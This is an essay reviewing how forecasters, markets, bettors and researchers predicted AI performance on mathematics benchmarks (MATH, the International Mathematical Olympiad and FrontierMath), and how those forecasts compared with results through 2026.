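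The Metaculus crowd's forecast on the same date was much like his but a little more optimistic. He judged it slightly better than his own because he had underestimated MMLU by more than he had overestimated MATH. Hypermind's forecasters had until 14 August 2022, four weeks longer, and could read his published reasoning. Even so, the MMLU result was far outside their distribution, as it had been the year before.

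The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was harder to rank because it asked about benchmark scores in 2024 and 2030, but not 2023. Steinhardt compared its 2024 forecasts with Metaculus's August 2023 predictions, because Metaculus had an extra year of information. His final ranking put Metaculus and himself roughly level at the top, followed by the tournament's AI specialists, then its superforecasters, and Hypermind last.

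This ranking doesn't reliably show who was best at forecasting machine mathematics. Hypermind came last because of MMLU. Steinhardt judged Hypermind's MATH forecast better than his own because it was narrower and still included the result. The two middle places depend on how closely people agreed with a later forecast, which is a weaker test than agreement with events. On MATH alone, only Hypermind, Metaculus and Steinhardt could be scored in 2023, and all three did well.

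A year earlier, Steinhardt had thought that AI researchers underestimated progress even more than generalist forecasters did. He reversed this view in *AI forecasting two years in* because the tournament's AI specialists seemed to have done better than its superforecasters. He suggested that researchers who register a forecast are more likely to be right than those who don't. He also attributed some of the change to effort. What he had called expert forecasts in 2022 were mostly remarks from hallway conversations, whereas the tournament's specialists had to write down numbers, with a small payment for accuracy. He concluded that experts could forecast well with a bit of training and the right incentives.

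That explanation is plausible, but the 2021 evidence counts somewhat against it, because Wei had given a number and it was worse than the crowd's. Steinhardt also raised a simpler possibility, that the AI specialists had heard about Minerva in time. Google released the result shortly before the tournament's first forecasts were due, and a superforecaster who missed the news would have started from a record of 7% instead of 50%. In that case the specialists' advantage came from following the field closely rather than from foreseeing a jump.

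The second round was also an easier test. In the first, the record had hardly moved before it rose by 43 points in under a year. In the second, it rose by 19 points, starting from a system whose strengths and weaknesses people could study. Forecasters had also just seen the first forecasts miss, and one tournament participant cited Hypermind's error as a warning not to underestimate progress again. So the good results of 2023 are evidence that forecasters can adjust quickly after a surprise, but much weaker evidence that the same people would have predicted Minerva's result.

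At about the same time, Steinhardt registered a forecast for 2024 with a median of 80.7% and a 95th percentile of 97.5%. The record never rose above 94.8% during 2024, so it stayed within his range. The tournament's AI specialists had almost the same median but a lower upper limit. Steinhardt thought the difference came from practice at calibration, because most novices make their ranges too narrow.

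Metaculus's forecast for the MATH benchmark is less impressive than it looks, because people could revise it until the question closed. Matthew Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked Metaculus users what the record would be at the end of 2024. The community forecast was 95%, from 76 forecasters, and the answer was 94.8%. But the question was open from December 2021 until 1 January 2025, and the site displays the latest community forecast. By the end, the record was public, and forecasters needed only to judge whether anyone would beat it in the last few days.

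The crowd's earlier forecasts are a better test of its skill. In August 2023, the Metaculus median forecast for 2024 was 88.9%, about six points below the best score at the end of 2024. That is respectable for a forecast made more than a year ahead, though again a little low.

### A bet against fast progress

In April 2022, a few months before Minerva, a post on the forum LessWrong put the chance of AI becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30%. Barnett, who had written the Metaculus question, and Tamay Besiroglu replied with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offering to bet up to $1,000 that AI would pass no more than one of seven milestones by a given date.

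Two of the seven milestones were mathematical. One was a score above 90% on MATH without a calculator, and the other was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The rest were:

- a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU;
- a score above 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark;
- a single model trained with more than 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or on hardware that would cost a billion dollars;
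- a robot that could reliably wash dishes and put them away at close to human speed;
- Tesla cars that could drive themselves with less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Barnett and Besiroglu offered one bet at even odds for 1 January 2026 and another at three to one in their favour for 1 January 2030. Tomás B. took the 2026 bet at $500 each, and Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 bet, risking $1,500 to win $500. At three to one, Barnett and Besiroglu would come out ahead on average if they had more than a 25% chance of winning. Some readers objected that a person could gladly offer that bet while believing AI would probably pass several milestones by 2030. Barnett agreed, and expected to lose the 2030 bet but thought it worth making at that price. The 2026 bet is the clearer forecast, since nobody should offer it at even odds without thinking that AI would more likely than not pass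 at most one milestone in under four years.

After Minerva's result, Barnett put the chance of winning the bet at 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. By November 2022, Barnett expected to lose, and he conceded and paid in March 2023. Besiroglu did the same in December 2023. The MATH record was still far below 90% when Barnett conceded, so the concession amounted to a correct forecast that models would reach that score.

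In a comment on the Manifold market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett admitted having thought too little about the milestones and not noticing that the bet would be lost if past trends simply continued. In a longer retrospective added to the original offer, Barnett wrote that the computing power used for the largest models had been doubling about every six months, and that another three and a half years at that pace would easily pass the threshold. Scores on MMLU were also on course to exceed 90% within a few years. Of the seven milestones, Barnett still thought only the dishwashing robot had been a sound choice.

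Extrapolation would not have helped with MATH, though, because in April 2022 the record had been stuck at about 7% for a year, and a straight line through it would have stayed far below 90%. Barnett's mistake was instead to forecast without reading the problems. Barnett downloaded the dataset only after Minerva, having relied until then on other people's descriptions, including those of the researchers who made it, and on selected examples in blog posts. Barnett estimated that about 80% of the problems were routine exercises that required no real mathematical insight. The 6.9% record had also come from a version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that was already far behind the best systems when Steinhardt's contest opened. The record was a poor measure of what AI could do in 2021, and the Hypermind forecasters, Lifland and Samotsvety had all started from it.

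Barnett at first took this to mean that MATH was surprisingly easy, not that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics, and so moved the forecast date for human-level AI by only a few years. A critic on the forum replied that if existing models could already have solved many of the problems, people had been underrating those models, which was a reason to expect everything sooner. The critic proposed dropping MATH from the list and betting again on something harder. Barnett declined, partly for lack of a good replacement.

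If MATH was merely easy, AI should have taken much longer to do well on harder mathematics, but it did not. The MATH record was above 90% by the end of 2024, and in July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. These two milestones alone were enough to lose the 2026 bet, more than five months before its deadline.

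## How unlikely did forecasters think an Olympiad gold medal was?

In 2022, a group of superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Domain experts in the same tournament gave it 8.6%. Systems from two companies reached that score in July 2025. This is the best-documented forecasting miss in machine mathematics, because several groups and individuals made numerical forecasts of nearly the same event over almost four years, and some explained their reasoning.

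### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts. Its organisers mainly wanted to know why informed people disagree about threats to humanity, and whether such people could persuade one another. They included short-run questions, such as those about AI benchmarks, to check later whether forecasters who answered them accurately held different views about the distant future.

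The tournament was much more demanding than Steinhardt's Hypermind contest. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. The organisers next merged these into mixed teams. Finally, each team read another team's reasoning before its members settled their final forecasts. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the incentives rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

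By mid-2025 the organisers could settle 38 of the 172 questions. Four of these were about how AI systems would perform on MATH, the Olympiad, MMLU and QuALITY, a multiple-choice test of reading comprehension on long texts. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to the actual results, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported it, and each group's median forecast for the year of the medal.

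| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average of the four | 9.7% | 24.6% |
| Median year for Olympiad gold | 2035 | 2030 |

The median superforecaster's predicted date for the medal was ten years too late, and the median expert's was five years too late. The percentages for the other three questions depend partly on the score ranges the organisers used.

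The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four questions. They gave the medal almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but the questions weren't independent, so the evidence is far weaker than that. Even the experts gave the medal only an 8.6% chance, and AI won it less than three years later.

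Some superforecasters may have missed the news of Minerva before their first-stage forecasts on MATH, as Steinhardt suspected, which could excuse a low first forecast. But they then worked in teams with specialists who followed the field, and they could revise their forecasts until 31 October, four months later. Their final forecasts should have taken Minerva into account, yet as a group they still gave the eventual MATH result less than half the probability that the experts did.

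Minerva seems to have influenced their view of the Olympiad even less. Almost a year earlier, before anyone had seen Minerva, the crowd on Metaculus had given AI about an 8% chance of gold by 2025. Some of the superforecasters' extra caution is reasonable, because their forecasts covered a year less and the definition of the medal varied between forecasts, as a later section explains. They may also have regarded MATH, where only the final answer counts, as poor evidence about a contest that requires proofs.

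### Yudkowsky and Christiano

The best-known individual forecasts of the medal came out of an argument about how AI would advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects sudden jumps. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI, expects fairly smooth progress that people can mostly see coming. In November 2021 they looked for an event to which they would give different probabilities, and had trouble finding one that would happen before AI had transformed the world.

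Yudkowsky suggested theorem proving. He thought the field had attracted little effort and might need only one good idea to advance, and said he wouldn't be surprised if a run of shocking results in 2023 led to an Olympiad gold in 2024. Christiano put the chance of that at about 1%. When someone pointed out that Metaculus forecasters gave an 8% chance by 2025, with a median date of 2039, Yudkowsky doubled the 8% to at least 16%, and Christiano said less than 4%.

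Christiano had competed at the Olympiad in 2008 and at first relied on his memory of it. He then went through the ten contests from 2011 to 2020 and considered whether a very impressive theorem-proving program could have won gold at each. Gold looked out of reach in four and hard but possible in another four, and he could imagine a machine winning it in the other two, 2011 and 2015. He had underestimated how often a contestant could win gold by solving only four of the six problems. A program would also have several yearly attempts and would need only one easy paper.

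So Christiano raised his forecast to 8%, and kept 4% as his forecast that an AI would solve the hardest problem on the paper. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the terms. An AI built before the 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 contest had to be capable of winning gold at that contest, under the time limits of the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing proposal for a machine that wins gold. Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky wanted to require the system to be open source, as the Grand Challenge did.

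The two men bet credit rather than money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn one "bit", meaning that an observer who had trusted them equally should trust him twice as much as Christiano, because the 16% probability he gave was twice Christiano's 8%. If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn about an eighth of a bit, because the 92% probability he gave that outcome was only slightly more than Yudkowsky's 84%. Christiano said a gold would raise his own probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, but warned that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

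Some readers thought both numbers were too low. One gave 30%. Another, who had won an Olympiad silver medal in 2016 and served on the jury of a similar contest, argued that existing algebra software could solve most of the geometry problems once somebody had translated them. This reader thought a specialised program might score 35 points on the 2015 paper without coming close to solving the hardest problem. On the 2025 paper, AI systems scored 35 and failed on the hardest problem, though they were not specialised programs of that kind.

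Christiano conceded after the July 2025 contest. Yudkowsky won one bit under the agreed rule, and he had also been right that the field could move abruptly, but he had given the medal only a 16% chance by 2025. Christiano's forecast for the hardest problem held up. Under the rule he had written in advance, the hardest problem was number 3 in 2024 and number 6 in 2025, and the leading systems failed on both.

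Shortly before the contest, Christiano had explained his low forecast in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He called his first reaction a classic case of overestimating the difficulty of tasks in one's own field. He thought this bias, along with a wish to stay consistent, had also lowered his final forecast, but he did not think it was the main cause, because public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He had also misjudged how an AI might win gold. He had imagined a traditional theorem prover solving the mechanical problems in an easy year, and thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard combinatorics problems, which tend to need a new idea each time.

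### What the markets thought

The same comment appeared on a Manifold market where traders had been betting play money on the outcome since February 2022. One early trader pushed the price down from 58% to 40% and complained that the long wait tied up funds that could earn more elsewhere, which is why prices on distant events can stay wrong for a while.

In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that its systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had solved four of the six problems at that year's Olympiad, scoring 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, and people translated the problems into Lean for it. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, AlphaProof generated several hundred candidate answers, eliminated most with counterexamples, and tried to prove the rest. Some solutions took up to three days, while human contestants get nine hours for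 all six problems.

The price jumped 20 points on a leaked report of this result, which the publisher withdrew, and another 30 on the official announcement. It reached about 69%, so it had probably been near 20% before the leak. A later copy of the market page shows traders buying at 70% and then 82% over the following months, and by early 2025 some were paying 91%. The price had fallen to 45% by 12 July 2025, days before the contest.

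The table puts the main forecasts together.

| Date | Forecaster | Chance of gold by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Metaculus | 8% |
| February 2022 | Christiano | 8% |
| February 2022 | Yudkowsky | 16% |
| October 2022 | Superforecasters | 2.3% |
| October 2022 | Domain experts | 8.6% |
| July 2024 | Manifold, after the silver | 69% |
| Early 2025 | Manifold | 91% |
| 12 July 2025 | Manifold | 45% |

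The price probably fell in 2025 because publicly available models were performing poorly. In March, none of them did well at first on the USAMO, the American national Olympiad, which is about as hard as the international one. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, written just before the contest, noted that the best general-purpose language models could solve two of its six problems. Traders could see those scores but not the models that OpenAI and Google were about to enter. The price rose to 93% when OpenAI announced its result.

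A few people bet money on the medal well before the silver. In 2023 a former candidate for Brazil's Olympiad team bet $500 at even odds against Michael Vassar, a former president of Yudkowsky's institute. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* argued that a proof checker such as Lean can check whether a system has succeeded, so the system could improve by practising against itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero had done at chess and Go, and that only a good way of searching for proofs was missing.

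That describes AlphaProof well, and AlphaProof nearly won gold in 2024. But the systems that won gold in 2025 were language models that wrote ordinary prose without a proof checker. One reader of the post also wrongly expected the winning system to be useless at most other things, as Go programs are.

### The gold medals of July 2025

OpenAI announced its result on Saturday 19 July 2025, and Google DeepMind followed on Monday. Each company's model solved the first five problems completely and failed on the sixth. Both scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. Reuters' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* (2025) reported that no AI system had previously reached that threshold. Five human contestants had perfect scores.

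OpenAI tested an experimental reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. According to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, the model worked under the same conditions as the human contestants, with two sessions of four and a half hours, the official problem statements, and no tools or internet. It wrote its proofs in English, and three former Olympiad medallists graded each proof independently and had to agree on the score. OpenAI stressed that it had not built the model for the Olympiad, and said the model recognised that it had no valid solution to the sixth problem.

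Google DeepMind used a version of its Gemini model that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. The company gave it extra training on proofs, a collection of good solutions to earlier problems, and general advice on Olympiad questions. *GDM also claims IMO gold medal* notes that the Olympiad's own graders marked Gemini's work but not OpenAI's. Both attempts met the time limit, which the 2024 result had exceeded, disqualifying it for Christiano's bet.

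### Was the gold less telling than it looked?

Several people who knew the contest well thought that the medal showed little. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) makes the most detailed case, using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. An Olympiad exam normally has two easy problems, two medium and two hard. Chen rated the five problems that the models solved in 2025 at 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and the sixth at 50, which means "brutal" on his scale. Only one other exam since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower.

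AI had already solved harder problems than those five. Google's model had solved one rated 30 from the USAMO by May 2025, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The sixth problem was so hard that no language model found the right answer. So the exam could hardly have revealed a new ability, because nearly every problem on it was either already within AI's reach or far beyond it.

Epoch AI did say the models had become more reliable. Each had one submission per problem and wrote five proofs without a logical gap, in a form that no program could check. The models also had odd weaknesses. They seemed to lack spatial intuition on the first problem, the easiest for people. A human can see at a glance that deleting one side of a triangular arrangement leaves a smaller copy of it, but the models needed paragraphs of algebra to reach the same conclusion.

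This is a good argument about what the medal revealed in July 2025, but it doesn't excuse the forecasters' error. If AI could already solve such problems in May, the ability arrived even earlier than the medal. An easy paper was also foreseeable. Christiano had gone through ten years of papers to estimate how often one would turn up, and he included that chance in his 8%. Luck probably affected the exact year, since one harder problem among the five might have left both companies with silver. The medal would then have come in 2026 at the latest, and the superforecasters' median would have been nine years late instead of ten.

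Other critics objected to the comparison with human contestants. A mathematician pointed out in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* that a model may generate many solutions and submit the one it rates highest, as if several students worked separately and handed in only the strongest answer. Terence Tao, a mathematician and Olympiad gold medallist, listed other changes that would greatly change a student team's results, such as extra days, hints from the team leader, or quietly withdrawing after a bad performance. Gregor Dolinar, the Olympiad's president, said the organisation could not validate the companies' methods or how much computing power they had used.

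*A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* mentions a similar worry among the graders. The Olympiad publishes contestants' marks even when they are zero, but a company that did badly might never have disclosed its result.

These objections matter a great deal for ranking AI systems against each other or against teenagers, but less for judging the forecasts. Christiano's terms let a system generate many candidates, provided that it chose between them itself and submitted one. He ruled out a company making a hundred separate attempts and reporting whichever won. Nobody outside the companies could fully check whether any had done this, but two laboratories reached the same score in the same week, a third company, Harmonic, solved the same five problems with formal proofs, and outsiders could read the solutions.

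The gold-level scores came from a few unreleased systems. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new competition problems before they could have seen the answers, found that publicly available models scored below 40% on the same exam. But the gap was not large. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved one problem and came close on two more, and an academic team reported that it reached the gold-level score with a better procedure for generating and checking its attempts.

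Another objection was that Olympiad success is weak evidence of research ability. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of AI claims, argued in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* that the contest tests skills that are far from the most important ones in original mathematics. He called former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's prediction that AI would be a world-class mathematician within a year "pure fantasy". The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in Willison (2025), was impressed by the gold but wrote that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. He noted that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years.

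A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, came sixteen months later, in November 2026. Litt had not ruled this out, since he had allowed that the obstacles he listed, such as long-term planning and a lack of training data, might be solved soon. He was right that an Olympiad medal alone did not imply that such a proof was coming. But anyone who took the difference in working time as a sign that research would stay beyond AI for many years made the same kind of error as the people who had predicted the medal for the 2030s.

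### A perfect score in 2026

At the July 2026 Olympiad in Shanghai, RedNote, the Chinese social media company also known as Xiaohongshu, entered a model for the first time. The model solved all six problems, scoring 42 out of 42. Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that the model, dots-note-3.0, was still in testing and was the smallest in its family. Huawei's system Celia also got full marks, as did seven of the 666 human contestants.

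The conditions were tighter than in 2025. The organisers gave the companies the problems only after the human contestants had finished, set a time limit for submissions, and graded the solutions. According to GMA's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, RedNote said the rules strictly prohibited human intervention during the test. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, then gave the same problems to four other models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot, and reported that all four scored 42.

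Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* reports that a DeepSeek model reached a gold-level score on the 2026 exam for about twelve cents. Cline, which sells a coding assistant, ran several attempts and counted the best result on each problem, so a reliable gold cost more than that.

A perfect score requires solving the hardest problem on the exam. Christiano had given a 4% chance that an AI would solve that problem by 2025, and one did so a year after his deadline.

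## Did forecasts of FrontierMath scores do better?

Forecasters came much closer on FrontierMath than on MATH or the Olympiad, at least for 2025. In a survey of 421 people that closed in January 2025, the median forecast for the best score by the end of December was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. But the median among people who answered in the first few weeks was about 30 points too low, and most forecasts for 2026 and 2030 have also been too low.

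### What the mathematicians expected

When Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, the best models had nearly the same scores on older benchmarks such as MATH. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the new problems, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level. In the first tests no model scored more than 2%.

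Epoch AI showed FrontierMath problems to the Olympiad coach Evan Chen and to three winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics: Terence Tao, Timothy Gowers and Richard Borcherds. All four found them exceptionally hard. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) quotes Tao as saying that, without a true specialist, "in the near term basically the only way to solve them" was to pair "a semi-expert like a graduate student in a related field" with a modern AI system and algebra software. 量子位 reported that Tao also thought the hardest tier might remain beyond AI for several more years.

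Epoch AI also interviewed the four about when AI might do mathematical research without human help. Borcherds said "I'll go for about ten years or so", and recalled strong chess players who had once been sure that computers would hit a wall. Tao said "I don't see that happening" about unaided research within three or four years, though he thought a decade might be enough with investment on the scale of the Manhattan Project. These forecasts are about research rather than benchmark scores, and it is too early to tell whether their dates are right.

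Tao and Chen saw a shortage of training material as a major obstacle. Many research areas have only about a dozen relevant papers, and mathematicians publish their best proofs but not the failed attempts that students learn from. The interviewees suggested collecting data from mathematicians at work or generating it with proof checkers. Epoch AI added that reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, could improve a model's chains of reasoning. None of the interviewees had mentioned this method, which OpenAI had already used to build its o1 model.

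### From 2% to 24% in six weeks

In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, and reported that it scored about 25% on FrontierMath. The previous record was 2%. Binksmith and colleagues, who were running the survey at the time, recorded the score as 24%, their best guess after allowing for how much o3 cost to run.

The true jump was probably smaller. In Epoch AI's own tests, o3's highest score was 18.7%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used more computing power or better supporting software, or tested on a different set of problems. Later evidence gives little support to the suspicion that OpenAI's models had an unfair advantage because the company had access to most of the solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that a later OpenAI model did better on problems whose solutions the company had than on the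 other problems in Tiers 1 to 3, and worse in Tier 4, but neither difference was statistically significant.

The jump did not refute Tao either, because his remarks were about research-level problems and a model could score 24% by solving only undergraduate ones. It did show that the 2% record was a poor predictor of the next model's score, as the 6.9% record on MATH had been before Minerva.

### The survey for 2025

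AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, ran its survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, so o3 was announced partway through. It found most respondents through posts on X and its monthly newsletter, and they were an unusual group. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, whereas the AI researchers in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey put the date at 2047. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

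All the questions were optional, and 353 people answered the one about FrontierMath. Of the 132 who also gave a valid 80% range, about three-quarters gave one that contained the result. That is close to the 80% expected if the ranges were well calibrated, but it is based on a single question.

The overall median was accurate partly by luck. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, by the AI Futures Project, which worked on the survey, reports that 138 people forecast before o3 and 275 after it. The medians in this table follow from the errors Epoch AI gives for each group on FrontierMath.

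| Respondents | Record when they answered | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Signed error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before o3 | 2% | About 11% | About 30 |
| After o3 | About 24% | About 50% | About −10 |
| Everyone | | 40% | 0.7 |

Respondents who answered before OpenAI announced o3 were far too low, and those who answered afterward were somewhat too high. The second group was twice as large, and the combined median happened to be 40%. The median would probably have been near 11% if OpenAI had announced o3 in late January, after the survey closed, and near 50% if it had done so in mid-November.

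The split also helps explain why the later forecasts were better. People who answered before o3 had the same one-year horizon and came from the same places as those who answered after it, but their error was three times as large. So neither the short horizon nor the kind of people can be the main reason. The most obvious difference was the new score. The groups may have differed in other ways, since people weren't assigned to answer early or late, but it is hard to think of a difference that would move the median by 40 points.

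Respondents who had seen o3's result forecast the improvement better than the table suggests. They started from OpenAI's figure, but the final score came from Epoch AI's own tests, which often give lower results. They expected a rise of about 26 percentage points, from 24% to 50%. Epoch AI measured a rise of 22 points, from 18.7% to 40.7%.

Some people with close knowledge of the benchmark overestimated progress in 2025. The Epoch AI researcher who analysed the survey had written in May that the score would clearly pass 50% by the end of the year. The researcher thought 75% was a reasonable forecast, because three-quarters of the problems were at graduate level or below. In hindsight, the researcher gave too much weight to o3's jump, and the difficulty levels did not match which problems models could solve. For example, models could sometimes guess the answer to a hard problem from an informal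 argument.

A forecast based on human scores had a similar result. Epoch AI gave 23 of the problems to eight teams at MIT, made up of about forty strong undergraduates and specialists. The teams had four and a half hours and internet access. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and 35% were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 22%. After adjusting for difficulty, Epoch AI estimated the human level on the whole benchmark at between 30% and 50%, and thought AI would probably be unambiguously above that by the end of 2025. The top AI score at the end of the year was 40.7%, near the middle of that range.

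People's broader expectations about AI made little difference to their accuracy. Respondents who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 gave higher forecasts for FrontierMath than the rest. But across the survey's five benchmarks, which also covered coding, hacking and computer use, they scored slightly worse than people with later dates, though the difference could easily be due to chance. As Epoch AI points out, a person may expect human-level AI to take decades because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it, not because they expect scores to rise slowly. Since 90% of respondents expected such machines by 2040, the comparison also provides little evidence about people who think they are fifty years away.

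Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, registered forecasts about a week before o3. Cotra recounts in Planned Obsolescence that they were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. The FrontierMath forecast was too low, as experts' forecasts of AI progress in mathematics usually were.

### A benchmark with wrong answers

The 40.7% result probably understates what AI could do at the end of 2025, because a model gets no credit for solving a problem correctly if the stored answer is wrong. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. Epoch AI says the corrected version of June 2026 changed 135 problems and dropped another 12.

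How much the errors lowered the scores is unclear, because some may not have affected marking. If, as a rough upper limit, no system could earn a point on a third of the problems, a score of 40.7% on the whole set would mean about 61% on the sound problems. The post-o3 forecasts of about 50% would then have been too low as estimates of ability, rather than too high. The respondents did predict the published number well, which was what the organisers had asked for. But they could not have known about the errors, so part of their success came from a fault in the test.

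The errors also complicate an estimate from October 2025. Epoch AI had run GPT-5 on the benchmark 32 times. A single run solved 29% of the problems on average, and all 32 together solved only 46%, with fewer new solutions each time the number of runs doubled. All the models Epoch AI had tested had together solved 57% of the problems, and it concluded that existing models could solve less than 70%. Some of the remaining problems may have seemed too hard for the models only because the benchmark's answers were wrong.

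### Forecasts for 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, started a longer project in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its monthly surveys of 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists, but the panel has no separate group of mathematicians. For most quantities, participants give a median and a 25th and 75th percentile, and explain their reasoning. The next section, on research mathematics, covers the panel's forecast about the Millennium Prize Problems.

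The median expert thought AI would score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public said 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected AI to reach what the organisers called saturation, a score of 90% or more on Tiers 1 to 3. Across the whole survey, superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress.

In the first half of 2026, AI scores passed both median forecasts for 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored about 50% on Tiers 1 to 3, matching the public's forecast. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* then reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 87% on the corrected version, 12 points above the experts' forecast and three points short of saturation.

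The corrections helped because a model could now earn points on problems that had been impossible to get right. That is a weak defence of the experts, though, because they presumably meant to forecast how well AI would do on valid problems, which the corrected set tests better. The model also solved far more than the easier problems. In early 2025 about 40% of the benchmark was in Tier 3. If that share held, a model that solved every easier problem would still have needed about two-thirds of Tier 3 to reach 87%. By 量子位's account, Tao had expected that tier to last for several years, but AI had solved most of it after about 19 months.

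The panel's organisers had already noticed the same pattern on a hard programming benchmark. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that AI would score 33% on it by 2030, but a new model reached that score soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

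Some forecasts from the same months were closer. In December 2025, according to Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, traders gave a 55% chance that AI would score above 85% on FrontierMath before 2028. Claude Fable 5 did so about eighteen months before that deadline. Cotra predicted a score of around 80% on Tiers 1 to 3 by the end of 2026, reasoning that gains would slow as scores approached the maximum. Cotra also gave AI about an 80% chance of solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad, which it did in July.

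### The hardest tier

Epoch AI added Tier 4 in July 2025 because reasoning models were making quick progress on the first three tiers. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its 50 original problems. For each one, they did a few weeks of research in their own field and turned the result into a question with a checkable answer. The best model scored about 6% when the tier opened. By then, all models together had solved only three of the problems, using correct assumptions that they had not properly justified. Epoch AI warned on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades, as 量子位 recalled a year later.

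Even so, scores rose quickly. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of 48 problems, or 31%, up from the previous record of 19%. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. On the corrected version, GPT-5.5 scored about 75% and Claude Fable 5 about 88%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6% for that model. Astra also solved the last problem that no AI system had solved before. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the problem, said that earlier systems had tended to look for numerical shortcuts, but that Astra's solution was close to his own.

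AI Digest's second survey, which closed in January 2026, this time asked about Tier 4. The question also became a prediction market on Manifold, *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, where traders could keep updating their forecasts. Their median forecast for the best score by the end of the year was about 64% in February and about 68% in May. Both times, they gave only a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more, the range that includes Astra's result.

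The market's rules leave some room for argument about how it should settle. A corrected version counts only if it is of comparable difficulty, and a system may not cost more to run than paying a human to do the same work. Traders had good reason to doubt that any score could reach 90% on the old version, since Epoch AI later corrected or removed 19 of its 50 problems. The new version therefore explains part of the error, but not how quickly scores then rose from 75% to 97.6%.

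| Forecast | Benchmark and date | Median forecast | Best score reported | Signed error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel, public, 2025 | Tiers 1–3, 2030 | 50% | 87% | At least 37 |
| Panel, experts, 2025 | Tiers 1–3, 2030 | 75% | 87% | At least 12 |
| Cotra, start of 2026 | Tiers 1–3, end of 2026 | About 80% | 87% | At least 7 |
| Manifold, February 2026 | Tier 4, end of 2026 | About 64% | 97.6% | About 34 |
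| Manifold, May 2026 | Tier 4, end of 2026 | About 68% | 97.6% | About 30 |

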